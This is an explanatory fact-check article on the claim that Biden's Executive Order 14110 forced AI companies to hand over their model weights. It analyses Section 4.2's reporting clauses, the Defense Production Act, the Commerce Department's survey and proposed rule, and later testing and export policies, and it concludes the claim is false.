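# The claim that Biden's Executive Order 14110 forced AI companies to hand over model weights

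## The order, model weights and the claim

Executive Order 14110 was a directive on artificial intelligence that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It covered most of the federal government's dealings with AI, from the risk of AI-assisted weapons to visas for engineers. A small part of it applied to private companies. Developers of the largest AI models had to keep the government informed about those models, including information about their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and on which its behavior depends.

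The claim that Biden's order forced AI companies to hand over their model weights to the government is false. That item required companies to report who owned and possessed the weights and how they protected them. Companies did not have to deliver the weights, and the order gave no official a right to collect a copy. The claim confuses information about the weights with the weights themselves, and the difference is large because whoever possesses the weights very nearly possesses the model.

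### What weights are and why a copy matters

In Section 3(u) of the order, Biden defined a model weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs". When someone types a question into a chatbot, the computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into words. Different weights would give a different answer. The developer finds good weights by training the model. During training, software runs the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants.

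A single weight means little by itself. The models Biden's order targeted contain at least tens of billions of them, and people in the field call the whole collection "the weights." They are stored as computer files. RAND (2024), an American research organization that studied how to protect such files from theft, put their size at terabytes for the leading models of the time, which a few ordinary hard drives can hold. Someone who copies the files leaves the originals in place.

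RAND focused on the weights rather than other parts of an AI system, partly because they contain the results of nearly all the expensive work of building one. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a developer also needs data and know-how. Someone who obtains the finished weights can skip all of that. According to RAND, they then need only the model's architecture, the layout the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND said the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert may be able to infer it from them. It estimated the cost of running the model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

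The US government's fullest plain account of what someone can do with a copy of a model's weights comes from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that studied published weights under Biden's order. Some developers keep their weights private and let customers use the model through a website or an API, a way for one program to send requests to another. The customer sends text and gets text back, and the developer can watch for abuse and block customers. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own or a rented machine without the developer seeing how they use it.

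That person can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. NTIA gives the harmless example of adapting a model to a language its developer had neglected. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than building a model from scratch, and it works just as well for people with bad intentions. Developers commonly train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon. Those refusals are stored in the weights, so someone can remove them with further training and pass the altered model on to others.

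Keeping the weights private does not make a model safe. NTIA noted that users also get around the safeguards of closed models, by wording requests cleverly or, where the developer allows it, by fine-tuning through an API. But it found significantly fewer such safeguards on models with public weights.

A leak is also permanent, because a developer can close an account but cannot delete a file from a stranger's computer. NTIA gave the example of the French company Mistral AI, which deliberately published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed to be outside any one party's control. Weights have also leaked against developers' will. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and pointed to press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. NTIA's one qualification was that legal demands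 to take down very large or heavily used models have somewhat more chance of working, because those models tend to run in commercial data centers.

The Biden administration did not oppose publishing model weights. In Section 4.6 of the order, Biden wrote that making them widely available can bring "substantial benefits to innovation" as well as substantial security risks, and he told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report back on both. NTIA found that some of the benefits and risks have the same source. For instance, a hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send confidential data to the developer.

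Anyone, including government officials, can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a demand to hand over weights would matter only for companies that keep theirs private. With a copy of those weights, officials could run the model without the company's knowledge and retrain it for uses the company had refused. The copy would also be one more target for thieves, and a theft from a government server would be as hard to undo as a theft from the developer.

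### The order and the Defense Production Act

The American Bar Association's *What Is an Executive Order* defines an executive order as a signed, written and published directive from the president that manages the operations of the federal government. Such orders are therefore usually addressed to officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, an order has legal effect only if the president issues it under one of the powers of the office. Some of those powers come from Congress, which can nullify an order that rests on them.

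Most of Biden's order assigned work to federal agencies. The blogger thezvi, who read all of it the day after the signing and put its length at just under 20,000 words, wrote in *On the Executive Order* that it "mostly demands a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for American industry, had 270 days to produce guidelines on testing AI systems. The Energy Department had the same time to plan tools that would show whether a model could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Treasury had to publish a report on how banks should manage AI-related security risks, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had to hold two three-month technology competitions.

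The order affected companies mainly through Section 4.2, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters. The developers' duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that would make it much easier for non-experts to build biological or chemical weapons, that could automatically find and exploit software flaws against many targets, or that could evade human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. This rule makes sense because a person who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

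thezvi, who would have welcomed more regulation than he found, described the position of such a developer bluntly. A company training a model above the order's size threshold had to report that it was doing so and what precautions it was taking, "but can do what you want". He regarded the order as groundwork for possible later rules, and he thought it reasonable for people to worry about where it might lead. He did not find a demand for the models themselves.

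Biden needed a statute to put a duty on private companies, and he used the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War, and modeled it on the laws that had let the government direct industry during the Second World War (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). The Act lets a president steer private industry for national defense, a term Congress has widened over the decades to include natural disasters, terrorism and other emergencies. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it had done 53 times by 2023.

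The Act has three surviving parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to firms that expand the supply of critical goods. Title VII contains definitions and smaller powers. Presidents of both parties have used the Act for non-military purposes. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used it during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government gave priority to vaccine contracts and paid makers of medical supplies to produce more. In October 2026, the second Trump administration planned to use it to raise the output of gasoline and diesel, CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

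Biden's order cited the Act as a whole, but the power that best fits a demand for reports is Section 705, in Title VII, which lets the president "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise obtain such information" as the administration of the Act requires. Presidents have delegated this power to the Secretary of Commerce. Neenan and Nicastro note that its most familiar use is the industrial base assessment, a survey in which the Commerce Department asks companies in a sector what they make and whether the country's capacity to make it is shrinking. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no government body already has adequate data.

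Title II of the Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed the president to requisition materials and property, a power much closer to what the claim alleges. Congress let that title lapse in 1953, seventy years before Biden signed his order, and later repealed it. A lawyer might still argue that Section 705 covers weights because they are numbers in a file and therefore a kind of information. Biden's order did not raise that question, because it called for information about who had the weights and how they guarded them.

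### Reporting, testing access and surrender

A government that wants to monitor an AI developer can ask it for quite different things, and the false claim depends on confusing them.

The government can ask for reporting, which means the developer gives it information about a model or its weights but keeps the model. Companies voluntarily share similar information when they publish a model card, which describes a model's technical details, intended uses and test results. NTIA pointed out that developers can be open in this way even when their models are closed. Reporting can also include the results of red-team testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model fail or do harm. If a company's own staff do the testing and the company sends the findings to the government, officials learn about the model without having access to it.

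The government can instead ask for testing access, so that officials, or experts working for them, can use or examine the model themselves. They may type requests into the same kind of interface that customers use and study the answers, which does not require a copy of the weights. RAND observed that most uses of a model do not require free access to read the full weights, and that developers can put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. Some examinations go deeper. NTIA described arrangements in which vetted researchers, but not the general public, get access to the weights. This is close to handing over the weights, but it is still testing access if the examiners study them on the developer's own machines and do not take a copy.

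Surrendering model weights means giving the government a copy of them, which it can then use to run or alter the model without the developer's consent. The claim is that Biden demanded this.

The part of Section 4.2 that dealt with model weights worked like car registration. Owners who register a car tell the state who owns it and at what address, but they keep the car. Section 4.2 similarly required companies to report who owned and held the weights, and how they were protected. A car inspection goes further because a mechanic examines the car, but the owner still gets it back.

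The comparison to giving up car keys understates what surrender would mean for an AI company. A driver who gives up the keys immediately loses the use of the car, but may get it back in the same condition. A company that gave up its weights would still have its own copy and could keep operating, but the government would also have a complete working model. If the government later promised to return or delete its copy, the company could not be sure that it had made no others.

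## What Section 4.2 required companies to report

One sentence in Section 4.2 contains everything that Biden's order required AI developers to tell the government about their weights. In it, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require certain companies to provide the federal government, "on an ongoing basis", with "information, reports, or records ..." three matters, listed in clauses (A), (B) and (C).

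### The wording of clauses (A), (B) and (C)

Clause (A) required companies to report any current or planned work on training a dual-use foundation model, and how they protected that work from sophisticated attackers. Clause (B) required them to report "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and the physical and computer security around them. Clause (C) required them to report the results of red-team testing and describe what they had done to make the model safer.

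The word "regarding" applies to all three clauses, so each clause names a subject on which companies must provide information, reports or records. This is clearest in clause (A), since a company can describe "planned activities" but can't hand them over. Clause (B) likewise requires companies to report who owns the model weights and who has them. If the words "information, reports, or records regarding" were removed, it would require companies to provide the government with the ownership and possession of their weights, which is roughly the false claim.

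Biden probably named both ownership and possession because a company can own weights that someone else holds. For example, it may keep them on a cloud provider's machines or license a copy to a partner. An official worried about theft would want to know about every copy.

The second half of clause (B) covers how the company protects its weights, which implies that the company keeps them. A company could still give the government a copy while protecting its own, but Biden would have had to request that copy. Section 4.2 contains no such request and does not say how officials would receive, store or guard a copy.

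Clause (C) comes closest to the model itself because it covers what the model can do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself. The companies ran these tests themselves, so clause (C) required them to report but gave the government no access to test the models.

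The law firm Morrison Foerster, which advised technology companies, read the sentence the same way. *The AI Executive Order*, its November 2023 note to clients, described all three clauses as "compelled disclosures" and listed clause (B) under the heading "Information on Model Weights". The firm expected some companies to build models just below the reporting threshold to avoid sharing sensitive information. It did not warn clients that they would have to hand over a model.

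### Which models and computing clusters counted

The duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, so it could begin before any weights existed. Under Section 3(k) of the order, a model had to meet several conditions to qualify. It had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data, such as the next word in a text, without human-labeled answers. It had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, which for practical purposes are the weights, and be useful across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose the serious risks already described, or be easy to modify to do so.

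The last condition is hard to apply, because a company may not know how dangerous a model is until it has built and tested it. Biden told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for which models counted, and he set interim thresholds based on computing power. A company had to report on a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations (an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

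Morrison Foerster noted that OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train. That is about 1/318 of the general threshold. The firm also cited a *Time* report that a Biden administration official had said the threshold would miss existing models but probably catch the next generation of leading ones.

The interim thresholds do not mention dual-use foundation models, although clauses (A) to (C) apply only to them. Morrison Foerster suggested this was likely because any model above a threshold automatically met the definition. That explanation fits large general-purpose models well but biological models less well, because a developer could exceed 10^23 operations with a biological model of only a few billion parameters, which is too small to meet the definition in Section 3(k).

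Section 4.2 also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster (a group of machines that work together) to report its existence, location and total computing power. Under the interim threshold, this applied to clusters in a single data center with very fast connections between the machines and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Morrison Foerster estimated that this capacity would take around 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based on their advertised speed.

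In Section 4.2, Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The reports would have to give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. They would not have to include the model itself.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Engineers estimate the computing power for this kind of training with a simple rule: six operations for each parameter and each token. Two of the six go into running the model on the token, and four go into working out how to adjust the weights afterward. The total is

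6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

The rule is approximate, but it gives almost exactly the published training compute figure for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on about 300 billion tokens. The hypothetical model exceeds the threshold by a fifth, so its developer has to report. The smallest cluster covered by the separate hardware reporting requirement would take two weeks to train it at full theoretical speed, and longer in practice.

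Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes. A trillion weights then fill two trillion bytes, or about two terabytes.

Under clause (A), the company might report that it is training a trillion-parameter model at its data center in Ohio, expects to finish in June, and plans to start training a larger model in the fall. It would add that only certain employees can enter the building or change the training software, and that it checks its data for tampering.

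Under clause (B), a company might report that it is the sole owner of the weights, and that it keeps one copy in Ohio and an encrypted backup on a cloud provider's machines in Virginia. It might add that eleven employees can read the files, that each needs a physical security key to do so, and that any large outgoing transfer sets off an alarm.

Under clause (C), a company might report that its testers spent six weeks trying to get help with a biological weapon, and that the model gave useful answers in 9 of 400 attempts. It might then report that it trained the model further, repeated the test and got no useful answers. It might also report that the testers found the model could exploit two previously unknown software flaws, so the company decided to limit who could use it for security work.

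All of this fits in a document of perhaps thirty pages and less than a megabyte. The weights are about two million times larger and stay in Ohio and Virginia. An official who reads the report learns where the model is and what it did in tests, but cannot use the report to run the model.

The report would still be sensitive because it could tell a thief where copies of the weights are and who can open them. Under Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a company can ask the government to treat its answers as confidential. Officials may then publish them only if the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defense. A person who willfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A bill that a House committee approved in April 2026 would raise the maximum fine to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service.

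Section 4.2 contains no exception for open-weight models, so if the company publishes the same model's weights, it still has to answer clause (B), but much of the answer becomes trivial. The company can say that it created the weights, what license it released them under, and how it guarded them before publication. It cannot list everyone who has a copy, because anyone may have downloaded one, and it has no way to protect those copies.

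### Whether weights could count as "records"

The best textual argument for the claim relies on the word "records". Weights are a computer file, which a lawyer could call a record, so if companies had to provide records, perhaps they had to provide the weights.

The argument fails for clause (B), which covered records about who owned and possessed the weights and how the company protected them. These could include a license agreement, an access log or a security audit, but not the weights themselves, which contain no information about who holds copies of them.

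Clause (A) offers slightly more support for the claim. It covers records regarding "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training, and during training developers regularly save the current weights in files called checkpoints. A determined lawyer could argue that a checkpoint is a record of training. But if clause (A) already required companies to send in their weights, it would be strange for clause (B) to make them report who had those weights. Biden had also defined "model weight" elsewhere in the order and used the term in clause (B), so he could have demanded weights explicitly. And he asked for information, reports "or" records, so a written description of the training would be enough.

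The Defense Production Act is broader than the order. Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, allows the president to obtain information, require reports, and inspect the "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" of any person. A court can order a company to comply with a subpoena, and willful refusal carries the same penalties as a breach of confidentiality.

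Weights are property in the everyday sense, but officials do not acquire property by inspecting it. If Section 705 allowed them to inspect weights on the developer's machines, it would give them only testing access.

Under the section's rule on documents, a company can avoid producing records away from where it usually keeps them by sending the government a certified "true copy" or by agreeing with the government on a statement of what they contain. This helps a business that needs to keep its paper ledgers at hand. But a true copy of an AI company's weights would be the whole model, and the other option requires the government's agreement. A government lawyer who first persuaded a court that weights are documentary evidence could therefore argue for a copy.

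Using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to demand model weights would be a stretch. Ball and Frazier (2026), two specialists in AI policy, considered a related question in *Kicking the Tires* after press reports that the Trump administration wanted AI companies to give it early access to new models. They concluded that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities". They regarded Title VII, which contains Section 705, as a set of provisions for administering the Act, and its power to gather information as a way to find weak points in supply chains.

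A president who wanted the weights would probably turn to Title I of the Defense Production Act instead, since it gives the government power over contracts and also lets it allocate "materials, services, and facilities". The law professor Alan Rozenshtein discussed this power in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against the AI company. Rozenshtein stressed that Biden had used the information-gathering power in Title VII, called a move to Title I "an enormous escalation", and described the broader Title I powers as largely untested.

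Even if the Act were read broadly enough to let officials demand model weights, the claim would still be false, because that power has no effect on a company until an official uses it. A subpoena for the weights would have been a separate step, which the company could have challenged in court.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Critics of the order doubted that the Act authorized the government to require even the reports. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organization, concluded from the order's wording and later Commerce Department statements that the reporting requirements rested mainly on Section 705. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, published in July 2024, is the fullest analysis supporting the order, though it includes some reservations.

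The Commerce Department's industry surveys under Section 705 are compulsory and, according to a department notice in the Federal Register, usually cover subjects such as employment, supply chains, finances, production and research. So requiring companies to give the government private business information under this law was not new, but the questions in Section 4.2 were more unusual, especially those about dangerous capabilities.

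At a House hearing in March 2024, the technology policy analyst Neil Chilson argued that the president had no authority to impose the order's obligations on private companies. He objected that the government would be surveying a whole industry for risks unrelated to production, the purpose of the Defense Production Act (The Washington Times, 2024). Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, told lawmakers that the administration had rushed to regulate without a distinct delegation of power.

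Ashley Mehra, then a student at Yale Law School, made the most detailed version of the argument in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), written for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center. She accepted that Section 705 is broadly worded. But the president may use it only to enforce or administer the Act, and she read the Act as a law about ensuring the country has the goods and services it needs for national defense. Past presidents had used the Act for things like minerals, vaccines and ventilators, but AI was not in short supply. In her view, the reports looked more like preparation for future regulation than help with defense production.

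Mehra also thought courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges want clear permission from Congress before accepting that a statute gives the executive a power of great economic or political significance. She acknowledged that courts had traditionally applied it to agency regulations rather than executive orders. She cited *Youngstown*, the 1952 Supreme Court decision that blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War, as evidence that judges do not simply accept a president's view of his own powers.

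Her point about production has some force, because the reports required by Section 4.2 mostly concern what a product might do and hardly address whether the country can make enough of it. Her account of Biden's reasons is weaker, because the passages she cited about discrimination, lost jobs and the labeling of AI-made content come from the order's opening sections. Section 4.2 refers to national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure, which the Act includes in its definition of national defense. The section covers models that could pose serious risks, such as by helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

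LawAI called the public arguments against the order's legality "legally dubious", referring to the objections that the Act is about production rather than restriction and that AI is not a national emergency. The second objection is hard to reconcile with the Act's stated aim of meeting defense needs "during peacetime" as well as in emergencies, which Mehra herself quoted. Since 2003, Section 705 has expressly allowed the president to gather information for studies of American industry's capacity to support national defense.

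LawAI nevertheless found Biden's use of the section aggressive. Earlier surveys had covered an industry at one moment, whereas Section 4.2 called for reports indefinitely. The Commerce Department had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. LawAI also noted that when Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected to peacetime collection of industrial data, saying it would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

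Mehra and LawAI disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Mehra thought courts would probably defer to an order from President Trump requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, so she did not reject compulsory disclosure in principle. She also read clause (B) correctly, listing "ownership of model weights" among the details developers had to report.

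No one had challenged Section 4.2 in court when LawAI published its analysis, and Trump revoked the order six months later. Rozenshtein thought the order still mattered as a precedent, because it makes it harder for a company to argue that the Defense Production Act does not apply to AI at all. The precedent does not settle which demands the Act allows.

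## What the government asked for in practice, 2024 to 2026

Section 4.2 left it to the Commerce Department to demand the reports, and officials sometimes ask for more than an executive order calls for. Checking the claim therefore also requires looking at what the department requested.

### The first survey and the proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys defense-related industries, sent the first request on 26 January 2024. It was a mandatory survey of companies the bureau had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models, according to a rule the bureau later proposed in the Federal Register (2024). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at an event held by Stanford's Hoover Institution. Companies would have to tell the government about models trained with large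 amounts of computing power and about their safety testing, according to the law firm Akin Gump in *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

Major AI developers and computing providers answered the survey, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. In October 2024, the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* listed what companies had sent: the results of red-team tests, plans to train powerful models, and details of large computing clusters. The list does not include weights, but it is only a summary. It also omits how companies protected their weights, which Section 4.2 required them to report.

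The bureau called the survey a pilot when it announced a permanent version in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The proposed rule, published on 11 September 2024, would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to report if they carried out a training run above the order's general threshold, acquired a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau intended to cover biological models in a separate survey.

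Companies would have emailed a short notice every quarter, on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The bureau would then have replied with detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to supply anything missing and seven days to clarify an answer. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

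The rule named four topics for the questions, and the second repeated clause (B) of the order almost word for word. The bureau also defined weights in the rule and planned to ask who had them and how companies protected them. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), a law-firm post for companies that sell to the government, likewise described questions about the security around training and weights.

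The fourth topic was broader than anything in clauses (A) to (C). It covered "other information" about the safety and reliability of models, or about risks to national security, and the bureau added that its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. An official might have tried to use this wording to demand weights. That would have been an unusual use of a questionnaire, and the company could have raised the same legal objections as to a subpoena for them.

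The bureau also wrote that the government had to be ready to ensure that American dual-use foundation models "are available to the defense industrial base", meaning the companies that supply the military. That wording could worry a developer, but the purpose given in the next sentences is fairly ordinary. The bureau wanted to know how many companies were building such models so that the government could decide whether to stimulate their development. Wilson Sonsini read this as a hint of government funding.

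### Confidentiality, costs and the companies' complaints

The bureau promised to treat all answers as confidential under Section 705 of the Defense Production Act. It called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it.

In its reply, *RIN 0694-AJ55, Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with nearly 400 members, recommended keeping the answers in an isolated computing environment, warned against sending them by email and pointed to recent breaches of government-held data. It also asked whether the answers would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

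The association's other complaints were about paperwork. The bureau had estimated that up to 15 companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. SIIA calculated that this was about 333 hours per company, or about 83 hours per quarterly report, and said that, based on its members' experience, the work would take much longer. It asked for reports once or twice a year instead. It also suggested changes to the bureau's questions about outside evaluators, performance tests and pauses in development.

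The comment contains no objection to handing over weights. This is fairly strong evidence that the government was not demanding them, because a group that objected to the risks of emailing a questionnaire would almost certainly have objected to a demand for its members' most valuable files.

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, supported the rule and wanted companies to report more. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) suggested asking for the results of named tests of a model's biological and hacking capabilities. On weights, it proposed that companies describe which of the security measures in RAND's report they had adopted, without handing over the weights themselves.

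The bureau had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and there is no sign that it has done so since. Companies therefore never had to file the quarterly reports. The compulsory reporting that did take place was the January 2024 survey.

No public record identifies a model that passed the general threshold of 10^26 operations before the order's revocation. Developers rarely publish how much computation they used in training, so one may have passed it. In September 2024 the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, and wrote that the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". METR expected the rule to affect few organizations, "if any, at present". Even if no model passed the threshold, companies still had plans and computing clusters to report.

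### The revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He notified Congress in March in a letter printed as *House Document 119-28* (2025).

The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports from AI developers and, with it, the basis of the proposed rule. It did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order similar reports. The Act's confidentiality rule still covered what companies had already submitted. If companies had given the government their weights, it would have been unclear what should happen to the copies after the revocation.

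### The testing agreements of August 2024

In August 2024, while the Commerce Department was preparing its rule, its US AI Safety Institute signed model-testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would "receive access to major new models" before and after their public release, according to wording quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to the Department of Commerce, the institute had completed its first tests of an unreleased model by October.

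These agreements went further than Section 4.2 by providing testing access, but they were voluntary. Public descriptions of them mention access to models but not copies of the weights. The industry was already familiar with such testing, since METR had examined GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models before their release, in partnership with the developers.

The agreements did not depend on Section 4.2, and the testing outlasted Biden's order. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under Trump. In 2026 many other leading developers also made models available to it before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that preferred this arrangement to a new law. The Congressional Research Service pointed out two weaknesses in the original agreements: they had no provision for the public to see how the testing went, and they left out some leading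 companies.

### The export rule of January 2025

The Biden administration imposed one legal control on model weights, in a separate rule issued under different powers. In its last week, it published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which dealt mainly with exports of advanced computer chips. The rule also added a control on model weights, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. A company would have needed a license to send certain weights abroad.

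The law firm Thompson Hine noted that the control applied to certain advanced "closed-weight" models, so it did not cover weights that a developer had published. The control also covered some weights produced outside the United States, under a provision reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*.

Under the rule, the government would have decided whether weights could leave the country, which does not fit any of the three categories of reporting, testing access and surrender. A company that was refused a license would have kept its weights and continued using them in the United States. The rule was meant to stop copies from spreading, and a government collection of weights would have created more copies.

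The rule had little time to affect companies. Its key requirements were due to begin on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The older export rules remained in effect, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025).

Formally rescinding the rule took longer. The department sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration (Freifeld, 2026). After the withdrawal, the rescission was still only planned, according to *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* (BTW Media).

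### Executive Order 14409 and the 30 days of access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which involved the government more closely with the models than Biden's order had.

The order told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to a critic in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

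Trump's order does not mention weights. It makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against misuse by insiders. These protections would make sense whether officials held a copy of the model or only used it through an interface. The law firm WilmerHale told clients in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that handling trade secrets and model weights would require "careful negotiation". Officials may prefer to run classified tests on their own machines, since they might not want the developer to see the questions.

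The framework could settle the matter, but the White House has kept it secret. An official said in August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that in mid-October it was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered. However, open-weight models fall outside the review, according to the Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), which called the exemption odd. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part.

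On the public evidence, Trump's order is a program that gives the government access to models for testing. Some companies may have agreed to put a copy of their weights on government machines, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. Those companies would have handed over their weights by agreement, more than a year after Biden's order ended.

### The argument that access became licensing

Section 3(c) of Trump's order says that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On the day of the signing, WilmerHale concluded that developers would still control when to release their models.

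On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. As a result of the controls, the public as a whole lost access.

Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying the government had asked it to. In July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) centers on these events. It argues that no single step amounted to a licensing system but that together they did, because a developer that had watched what happened to Anthropic could hardly treat a government request as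 optional. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October piece on the unpublished framework, so the two should not count as separate confirmation.

Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, also criticized the approvals, calling them an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS repeated. The critic on LessWrong had already warned that the order was creating the systems needed for licensing.

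The main reply, made in an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, is that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But the controls on Anthropic came from export law, and OpenAI complied with a request, so neither case required the administration to claim a general power to license models. Conner's description fits what happened in June and July better than the disclaimer does, at least for the two companies involved. It is less certain how the framework has worked since, because so little of it is public.

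Even a full licensing system would be different from forcing companies to hand over model weights. A license controls whether a company may release its model, and the company can keep the weights private while it waits for a decision. The Center for American Progress, which is left-leaning and more sympathetic to Biden, compared the two presidents' orders. It counted two main kinds of regulation in Biden's order and called both small next to what Trump's administration had built.

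### Whether the government ever received weights

No public record shows officials demanding model weights under Executive Order 14110, or a company handing them over. A demand would most likely have appeared in the proposed rule, the department's account of what it had received, or the comments and client notes from people who represented the companies. These documents describe questions, test results and paperwork.

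The public record is incomplete because the companies' answers are confidential by law. A company that had handed over its weights might also have had commercial reasons not to disclose it. The lack of public reports therefore does not rule out that an official privately asked a single company for a copy.

It is much better evidence against a general requirement, which is what the claim describes. Such a requirement would have reached every company that received the survey, and their lawyers, engineers and cloud providers would have known about it. The companies would have had an obvious reason to sue, but none had by the time of LawAI's review, six months after the survey went out. They also had a chance to object publicly in the fall of 2024, when the bureau asked for comments on how often they should report and how it should store their answers.

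## Who made the claim and why the text was misread

No politician, company or prominent commentator is known to have said outright that Biden's order forced AI companies to give the government their model weights. People may have said it in podcasts, group chats or little-read posts, which are hard to search. Several statements on the public record come close, mostly from critics of the order.

### The closest statements

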